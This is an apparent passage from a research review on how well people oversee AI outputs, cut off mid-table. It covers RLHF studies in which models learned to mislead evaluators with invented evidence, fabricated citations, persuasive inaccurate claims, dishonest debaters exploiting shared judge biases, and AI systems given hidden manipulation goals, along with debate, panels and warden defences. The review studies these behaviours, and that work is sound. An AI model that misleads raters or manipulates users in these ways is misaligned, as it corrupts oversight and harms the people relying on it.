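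Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Approval is then 65%. The developer could raise it to 75% by making the model right 70% of the time. But approval would also reach 75% if the model were still right only half the time and its wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which change happened.

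### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In 2024 Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens, using models with about seven billion parameters, small by current standards. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and wrote an argument for each choice. Another wrote Python programs to solve puzzles.

The 35 people who judged answers about the passages were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

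The question-answering model had two versions, each trained with a different reward model as the proxy. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the proxy was whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the collection, because a pilot had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

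| Task and proxy | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

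The wrong answers had become more persuasive in several ways. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often gave muddled arguments, sometimes supporting option A at the start and option B by the end. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its reasoning errors subtler. It invented evidence both before and after, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. One invented passage contained precise economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

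After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Faulty programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the dataset's full test suite, while the program written before RLHF passed 58.3%.

In a further test, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead of the proxy. The models' answers improved and misled evaluators much less often, which supports the explanation that the proxy caused the problem.

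The time limit probably mattered, but the experiment can't show how much because the limit was the same before and after training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which would take around 15 minutes to read at a normal speed. Evaluators could consult the passage, but they had only three minutes, all of which they used, so they had no time to read most of it.

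### A dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the training had left the question-answering model little chance to be right. The software cut off the passages so early that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o's assessment. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

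Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena proxy, a newer model, prompts that made it reason before answering, and complete passages for both programs. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but returned to the shortened passages and a reward model that didn't see the story. Accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell while the proxy rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the model, the prompts or both, which they didn't test separately.

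*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that many companies without the largest budgets also cut off long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is reasonable, since hurried raters do resemble a reward model without the passage. The first is weaker, because a model that isn't given the story can learn only to sound right.

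The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It weakens the finding about people less, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the original study, human evaluators approved far more wrong answers from the models after training, even if that training was unusual.

The programming result is less affected. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the result depends on only ten evaluators and barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

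### More sources and more facts

Raters who don't check sources may prefer answers that have more of them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medicine to 12 openly available models. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and others had been trained further to follow instructions or match people's preferences. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before this further training and 56.7% after it.

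Asking for citations widened the difference, raising the invention rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. This shows what a rater who only counted sources would reward, but not that real raters judge this way or that their ratings caused the models to invent sources. Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase invention most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. The models may have invented sources simply because they were instructed to cite something.

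Experts may not be much better at checking citations. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed an AI system's answers in their own fields, and only one checked its citations without prompting. The others found wrong citations by accident. Ten people are too few to give a reliable rate.

A much larger set of experiments found that AI is also more persuasive when it gives more information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. In the main conditions, the model tried to move participants towards a set position, and they rated their agreement before and after. The team used GPT-4o to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

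A model told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when it was only told to be persuasive. Using facts and evidence also worked better than storytelling or appealing to the participant's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with an additional shift of about 0.3 points.

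However, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict changes in opinion and used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. On openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The researchers varied the reward, as Naboulsi's question would require, but they used it to select replies and studied persuasion, not citations.

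The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive after controlling for the number of claims. Telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The number of claims alone is a problem for a checker. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 factual claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, or six to seven false claims. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one false claim. Checking 22 claims at two minutes each would take 44 minutes, while the conversations lasted about nine minutes on average.

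These experiments measured changes in political opinion, which can't be scored as right or wrong, and nobody asked participants to look for errors. They are evidence about what makes AI persuasive, but they don't measure how often people accept false claims.

### Consulting a model that is right 75% of the time

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people correctly judge AI systems that know more than they do. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

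In Study 1, 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer as a probability, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They couldn't use any other source. For each person, the researchers picked three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly and one that it had got wrong.

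Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards (95% interval 68–74%), still below the model's 75%. The chance of a £6 bonus made no clear difference.

According to the published figures, the model's initial answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants got 72 of these right. The model was right on the other 576, but participants must have got about 100 of those wrong, since their overall accuracy was 71%. They therefore lost more right answers by disagreeing with the model than they gained.

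Even the 72 successes overstate participants' ability to spot errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, combined several pieces of information, or both. Contradictions can expose a weak model's errors, but a better model may defend a wrong answer without contradicting itself, as Wen and colleagues' models did after training.

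Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to show a reliable overall benefit. But they were significantly more accurate than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that reading an argument for the other answer makes people less likely to follow a mistaken model.

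The arguments also made participants less confident in the model when it was right, so the group that saw no arguments gave slightly better probability estimates overall. A judge who follows a model that is usually right can look well calibrated without getting better at recognising the model's errors.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in Study 1 spent a median of seven minutes per question, which may have been too short, and they had nothing to check the model against. Recchia and colleagues addressed both problems in Study 2. They hired 106 British freelancers who had already done well on a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban for $17.50 a question.

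For each question, participants did the following:

1. They gave an initial probability for each answer.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and gave a new probability.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final probability.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group beat the AI's 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

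The researchers changed the instructions and pay partway through. Among the first 67 participants, those with the suggested questions did slightly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. Among the other 39, who got a $15 bonus for each right answer and could research for longer, the difference disappeared. Few of them used the extra time, and this group was small, so the bonus may not be the reason.

On average, doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did provide some useful information. Participants with the bonus showed the same pattern.

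Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants had read the AI's answer before searching, and may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of it. A wrong legal answer might describe four rules correctly and then misapply a fifth. Looking up the first four would confirm what the AI said about them, but wouldn't show whether its answer was right. Similarly, confirming that Iran had attacked the naval base in Bahrain did not help expose the fake satellite image.

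But the study didn't isolate confirmation bias. Everyone in the two main groups saw the AI's answer first, so no randomly chosen group researched the question before seeing it. The instructions may have contributed too, because the first 67 participants had to spend any remaining time checking claims in the AI's answer. Some wrong answers may also have been so plausible that a fair search by a non-expert would support them.

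The closest thing to a comparison group was ten people who researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people with AI answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. If most people in the main groups followed the same AI's answers, we would expect their scores to be similar. But the ten weren't randomly assigned, and the group could have included two excellent researchers by luck.

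### An earlier success and its reanalysis

An earlier experiment by the AI company Anthropic had more encouraging results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested people on general knowledge and on passages they had little time to read. Participants who could consult an unreliable chatbot clearly outperformed both the chatbot and their own unaided efforts. The researchers chose questions on which they expected the chatbot to do better than people but still make frequent mistakes.

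Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on the general knowledge questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before reaching a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 and 5.8 messages. There was no such pattern on the passage questions.

The reanalysis suggests a simple strategy for the general knowledge questions, in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise trust the model's. If the person and the model can each answer questions that the other can't, together they can do better than either alone, even if the person never finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. The advantage would shrink as models become able to answer the questions that only people can answer now.

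The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern even if talking to the model helped. The strategy also doesn't explain the success on the passage questions.

### AI fact-checks of headlines

People don't always rely on an AI system, even when it could help them. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some saw only the headlines, while others also got human-written fact-checks, ChatGPT 3.5's answers, or the option to open those answers.

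The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's answers lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, though this could be chance (95% interval −10.0 to 0.9), and made almost no difference when people could choose whether to open them.

This doesn't show that people distrust a fact-check just because an AI wrote it. ChatGPT's answers were much less informative:

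| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Human fact-checks helped mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of those. A fairer comparison would put the same text under both labels.

When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When it gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. Both changes made people less accurate, and DeVerna and colleagues treat both as harmful. But neither reaction was foolish, because 18 of the 22 headlines that ChatGPT called false were false, and 13 of the 15 that got an uncertain answer were true. An uncertain answer was therefore good evidence that a headline in this set was true, although participants had no way of knowing that.

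Participants followed some of ChatGPT's mistakes but made little use of its correct answers about false headlines. Someone who disbelieved exactly the headlines it called false would have rejected 18 of the 20 false ones and only four true ones. But DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in those 18.

People who chose to open ChatGPT's answers were more likely to believe false headlines, even those ChatGPT had correctly identified as false. The answers may not have caused this, because people may have opened them mainly for headlines they already found believable.

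### When accepting every answer is sensible

In both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, accepting every answer would have scored 75%, slightly more than participants achieved by checking, but it would also have meant accepting every wrong answer. A high rate of false acceptance is therefore not always a sign of carelessness, because accepting everything can be the most accurate policy available to someone who can't reliably tell which answers are wrong.

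When a question has two possible answers, an overseer who wants to be right as often as possible should reject the model's answer only if it is more likely wrong than right. If the model is right 75% of the time, rejecting an answer requires evidence that is more than three times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. If the model is right 95% of the time, the evidence must be more than 19 times as likely. As models improve, vague suspicion becomes a worse reason for rejecting an answer, and a sensible overseer accepts nearly everything, including most of the remaining errors.

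The calculation changes when some errors do more harm than others. If a wrong dose would be 20 times as bad as the effort of a reliable check, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. The dose can therefore be worth looking up even when the overseer thinks the answer is probably right.

It also helps if the overseer forms an opinion before reading the model's answer. Suppose a person is right 73% of the time after independent research, like the ten people without AI answers, and the model is right 75% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. On the other 38%, the model will be right only slightly more than half the time. Always accepting the model's answer would still give 75% accuracy, but the person can use the disagreements to decide which answers need an expert. The benefit would be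 smaller in practice because hard questions are hard for both, so their errors overlap, and someone who reads the model's answer first may lose much of it.

Accepting every AI answer is much worse when the judgements are used for training. A user who accepts everything a good model says still gets mostly good answers, but a rater who approves everything gives the developer no information about which answers to discourage. A rater who approves whatever sounds right gives the developer misleading information.

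### How the evidence compares with that on verifiers

None of these experiments randomly varied how much time people had or whether they saw the answer before doing their own research. The table shows what the researchers did vary.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Output from before or after RLHF | Effect of the time limit |
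| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | Arguments for both answers, possible bonus | Effect of having no outside sources |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2 | AI-written research questions | Confirmation bias, effect of more time |
| DeVerna and colleagues | No fact-check, human or ChatGPT | Effect of the AI label |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Model, instructions, training, tailoring | Whether people would check the claims |

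Kamali and colleagues' experiment with AI images remains better evidence on time pressure, because it assigned viewing times at random. Study 2 does suggest that time pressure isn't the whole explanation, since people with 20 minutes and a search engine still accepted many wrong answers. But 20 minutes is very little time for a non-expert with a question about surgery.

The evidence for confirmation bias is somewhat stronger here than in the newsroom corrections, where outsiders had to guess what editors wanted to believe. Recchia and colleagues measured each person's confidence before and after the research and found that it rose. The cause of that rise is still uncertain, just as it was unclear why journalists in the role-play relied on a detection tool that matched their first impression.

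Access to sources mattered less in these experiments than the newsroom cases might suggest. Looking for the original would probably have prevented several of the newsroom errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators didn't have time to read the original they were given. The freelancers in Study 2 could search the whole web, but often lacked the knowledge to use it. This fits the possibility that some wrong answers are too hard for the person judging them to detect.

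In both settings, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether their judgements were right. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers about the passages with complete confidence after the model had been trained with RLHF. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people who rated arguments were about equally confident whether or not the argument contained a fallacy. People asked to spot deepfakes were likewise as sure of their judgements about fakes as about real videos.

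Most participants in these experiments were not experts in what they judged, and the programmers were students. A surgeon would probably reject more of the wrong surgical answers in Study 2, but none of these experiments compared specialists with non-specialists on the same AI output.

Newsrooms had less excuse for deferring than the participants in Study 2 did. Nearly everything a picture agency sends may be genuine, so trusting it is usually right, as it is with a good model. But a quick, free image search would have exposed the Afghan earthquake pictures, whereas a beginner can't quickly look up which of two Lojban translations is better. Overseers face both kinds of problem, sometimes in the same document. For example, they can check within minutes whether a cited court case exists, but they may need a lawyer to decide whether it supports the argument.

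## Experiments with debate, panels and other help for human judges

People who can't look up an answer might still judge it better if the check is organised differently. There was a hint of this in Recchia and colleagues' first study, where people who had read arguments for both answers coped better when the model was wrong. Other researchers have tested votes, group discussions, arguments between two AI systems, and an AI adviser that warns the user. Two-sided argument has helped human judges moderately in several experiments, though not in the earliest ones. In the one experiment that let judges discuss a claim with each other, they became more confident but no more accurate.

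### One claim under four procedures

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used pairs of claims about science and technology. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false claim is that the government funded exploratory research into such flights, then lost interest because they weren't viable.

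Suppose Clara has never heard of Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, and believes the false claim. She could judge the pair under four procedures:

- In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and Clara questions it. If it defends the false claim, she reads a plausible story about research budgets. She may never think to ask whether such an aircraft carried passengers.
- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. One tells Clara that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other insists that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. She still has to decide whom to believe, but she knows what they disagree about.
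- In a voting panel, Clara and two other people read the debate separately, and the majority's answer counts. In a weighted vote, a confident answer counts for more than a hesitant one.
- In a deliberating panel, the three discuss the debate before answering. Somebody who once saw Concorde land can tell the others, but a confident person who is wrong can also talk them out of the right answer.

The theory behind debate is that it's harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so the honest side should have an advantage. Consultancy is mainly a comparison. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

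Earlier experiments with human judges had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates in the first ones did not make judges more accurate on questions about a text. Two later experiments were more encouraging. In one, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, members of New York University's debate team argued about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used AI debaters on a similar task, and people judged the arguments better than AI judges did. In both later experiments, the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, so a debate could supply missing facts. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no such text and relied on the AI model knowing more than the participants.

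### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, pictures of black holes and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of claims on each. Their 507 online participants were not experts and had instructions not to look anything up. Each judged one pair:

1. The participant chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft.
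2. The participant chose between the two specific claims and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The participant read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned one copy as a consultant.
4. The participant chose again and gave a new confidence.

Recording beliefs first showed who changed their mind and in which direction. It also let the researchers balance the groups so that roughly half the participants started with the wrong general belief.

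The table gives the share of right answers before and after the debate or consultancy. The p-values include a correction for the large number of tests.

| Procedure | Judgements | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
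| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The changes of mind are better evidence for debate than the final scores are. In the main debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong claim to the right one and four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right claim and 18 to the wrong one, so a single adviser evidently moved people away from the truth about as often as towards it. Consultancy also raised average confidence more (from 57 to 73) than debate did (from 58 to 68). The procedures also differed in that participants questioned the consultant but only read the debates.

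The debate group's improvement was probably not due to chance, but its final score of 57.6% is unimpressive, since guessing would give 50%. With 92 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

The starting score of 41.3% is also unusual because it is worse than guessing, which is partly a result of the design. The false claims fitted the false general beliefs, and participants who held those beliefs chose the right claim only 20% of the time. After the debate they chose it 44% of the time, which is still less than half. A group that starts so low has more room to improve.

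Two other groups read the same kind of debate before their discussions. They started near 50% and gained 11 and 4 points. Among all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right claim and 25 to the wrong one. Ten points is a better estimate of the benefit than 16 because it depends less on one group that happened to start low.

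The researchers wrote the claims themselves and did not ask experts to check them, so some may be open to dispute. In the supersonic example, a well-informed judge might object that the ban had no existing market to constrain, because it dates from 1973, three years before Concorde's first commercial flights.

Confidence was a more useful guide here than in the deepfake experiments. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of answers after the debate were right. Answers with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the total. An overseer could use such ratings to decide which answers to send to an expert, although one in four of the confident answers would still be wrong.

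### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as their topic because many people had made up their minds about it, which is not true of mirror life. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant and had sources to cite. Participants could question it in either role.

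Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancy sessions, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. The gains reported in the abstract, 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for the sceptics, are the margins by which debate beat consultancy at the end. These margins differ mainly because consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The sceptics' margin could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and a direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

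The consultancy results show how much people relied on a single adviser. People ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the right answer and in 37% when it defended the wrong one. Half of those who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it, and three-quarters of those who started with the wrong answer changed their minds when the consultant defended the right one. Consultants were somewhat more persuasive when they were right, but this helped people little because the consultants defended the wrong answer half the time.

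Rahman and colleagues also compared judges' confidence with their accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had answered "50%" every time.

These results come from 68 people who each judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less information than 896 people would. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, which reached 78.5% after debate when they imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. The models may have learned the facts about COVID-19 in training, so this result doesn't show that AI judges weigh arguments better than people do.

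### What voting and discussion add

The weighted vote has the highest score in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but most of its rise, from 45.8% in a vote before the debate to 65.3% in a vote after it, is due to the debate. The participants didn't vote together. The researchers formed the 72 groups afterwards from participants who had read the same debate, so these results reuse the answers of people in the other groups and don't independently confirm that debate works.

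An old result, Condorcet's jury theorem, helps to separate the two effects. If three judges make unrelated errors and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that their majority is right is

*p*² × (3 − 2*p*)

With *p* at 58.6%, the average after the debates, this gives 62.8%, close to the 62.5% that majority voting achieved. Voting added about four points. Weighting the votes by confidence added less than three more points, a difference of two groups out of 72, which is too few to show that weighting helps.

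The theorem also works in reverse, as *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) explains. Adding judges makes a majority vote less accurate when each judge is usually wrong, as with the most convincing fake videos. Three judges with the debate group's starting accuracy of 41.3% would be right 37% of the time by majority vote. A panel is worth having once something else, such as a debate, has raised its members' accuracy above 50%.

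Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy, though confidence rose. In one condition, groups of two to four people chatted for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, one person exchanged arguments with two AI models, each defending one of the claims. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. An editor who feels surer after discussing a picture with colleagues may likewise have learned nothing new about it.

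Carro and colleagues found that wrong positions sometimes persuaded more than right ones in panels of AI judges. The researchers instructed each model to hold a true or a false general belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so the right answer had the advantage. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was statistically clear for panels of seven but not for panels of three.

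Requiring the uniform AI panels to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Debate had mixed effects on single AI judges. Without instructions about beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. A company that replaced its human judges with AI models couldn't assume that debate would help the models as it helps people.

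### Mistakes that all judges share

The jury theorem assumes that judges make unrelated mistakes. If seven judges are each right on 70% of questions and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 87% of the time. If all seven fail on the same 30% of questions, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and adding more judges who fail on those same questions won't improve the result.

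*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an article on the Alignment Forum, also distinguishes random human errors from systematic ones. A procedure can correct for random errors by asking people often enough, but it must also remain safe when people are systematically wrong. Debate makes systematic errors more serious because a dishonest debater can look for weaknesses that judges share. If judges all tend to believe precise statistics, the debater can invent some, as the trained models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

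Dishonest debaters have won in practice too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions earlier OpenAI studies with people in which such debaters used ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. A form of cross-examination helped against ambiguity, but later experiments with people haven't used it.

One proposed defence is a diverse jury. An argument that exploits a layperson's ignorance of aviation should not fool a retired pilot, so a debater facing both would need an argument that fools both. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of uniform panels. The mixed panels combined different models with different invented personalities, so either could explain the benefit. The researchers didn't vary the diversity of their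 human groups, and they assigned each debater a fixed claim, so no debater could look for claims that would fool everyone. AISI treats pooled judgements, confidence weighting and discussion among raters as open questions.

### An AI adviser that warns the user

An AI system trying to manipulate someone will not invite an opponent to argue against it. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a second AI system, a "warden", that reads the conversation and sends the user private warnings but can't block or change the other system's messages.

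Each of the 120 participants made four decisions after talking to an AI system. They hired one of two candidates, gave a coding assistant access to files, chose a business plan and invested in a fund. In two of the conversations, the AI system had a hidden goal, such as steering the user to a fund with a high broker's fee. It achieved the goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the manipulating system, Gemini 3 Flash.

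The warden cut successful manipulation by 38 to 45 points in three of the decisions, but by only 19 points in hiring, where the reduction could be due to chance.

The warden also made people distrust honest advice. When the AI system had no hidden goal, users made the right decision 8.6 points less often with a warden. In the hiring conversations, for example, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as manipulation. Some of these cases were harmless, as when users refused the coding assistant access to a folder but sent it the necessary files instead.

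Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, which is hopefully far more than in ordinary use. If only 10 of 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the warden would, at the same rates, prevent three or four bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If both kinds of mistake did equal harm, the warden would be worthwhile only when at least one conversation in five was manipulative. The warden makes more sense for rare, high-stakes decisions, such as granting access to a whole computer, than for every chat.

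Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations with AI models in place of users, and the warden reduced successful manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3%. The simulated users mostly followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect a person. A warden that checks for pressure and trickery may also miss an error that involves neither, such as a wrong dose recommended in a calm tone.

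### Narrowing a dispute to one point

A judge's job is easier if somebody can find the one fact on which a dispute depends. In Clara's case, that could be whether any supersonic airliner ever carried paying passengers, which she could look up in a minute.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, built a procedure for finding the central point of disagreement between two AI models that have given different answers. Over up to five turns, each model tries to identify that point, considers the other's evidence, and keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A judge then reads the exchange.

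All the judges were weaker AI models, so the results are limited evidence about how people would judge. On 620 difficult questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the judges scored 62.1% on average with this procedure and 49.2% with debate. Judges who read independent arguments from the two models, with no exchange between them, scored 57.0%. The exchange in a debate may therefore have confused such weak judges more than it helped them.

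The 62.1% is less impressive than it looks because the judges had little to decide. The two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always accepting the original answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The procedure also assumes that both models are honest, and Jiang and colleagues warn that the models can agree on a wrong answer.

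The procedure would be more useful to a human overseer if it stopped at the disputed point and left that for the person to check. For example, an agent's claim that the tests pass might depend on whether it ran them after its last change, which the person could check in the log. But many disputes, such as the choice between two Lojban translations, can't be settled by such an easy check.

### Second checkers and the power to stop publication

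Newsrooms have simpler ways to organise a check, such as asking a second person. If that person reaches a verdict before hearing the first checker's, the arrangement resembles a small voting panel. If the first checker begins by saying "I think this is genuine", it is closer to a discussion. If the second person assumes that the first has checked everything, the material may go unchecked, as happened with the SalamPix pictures.

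If the first checker catches six of ten fakes, a second with the same skill and unrelated errors would catch two or three of the remaining four. The real number would probably be lower because fakes that fooled the first checker tend to be harder to spot. It would fall further if the second checker examined only some of the pictures the first had approved.

Software can keep reviewers' judgments independent of an AI system's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as grant applications and research papers. The tool hides the AI system's assessment until reviewers finish their own, then shows the two side by side with the evidence for each point. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on one research paper but did not measure whether reviewers made fewer mistakes.

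Carro and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that checkers should judge separately, since voting added a little accuracy and discussion didn't. But they didn't compare people who had seen an earlier verdict with people who hadn't, and none of their participants were verifying news. A newsroom could make that comparison by mixing known fakes into a sample of pictures and hiding the first verdict from half of the second checkers.

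What happens when checkers disagree can matter more than how many there are. Imagine three checkers who each catch 60% of fakes and wrongly reject 10% of genuine pictures, with unrelated errors:

| Rule | Fakes stopped | Genuine pictures stopped |
|---|---|---|
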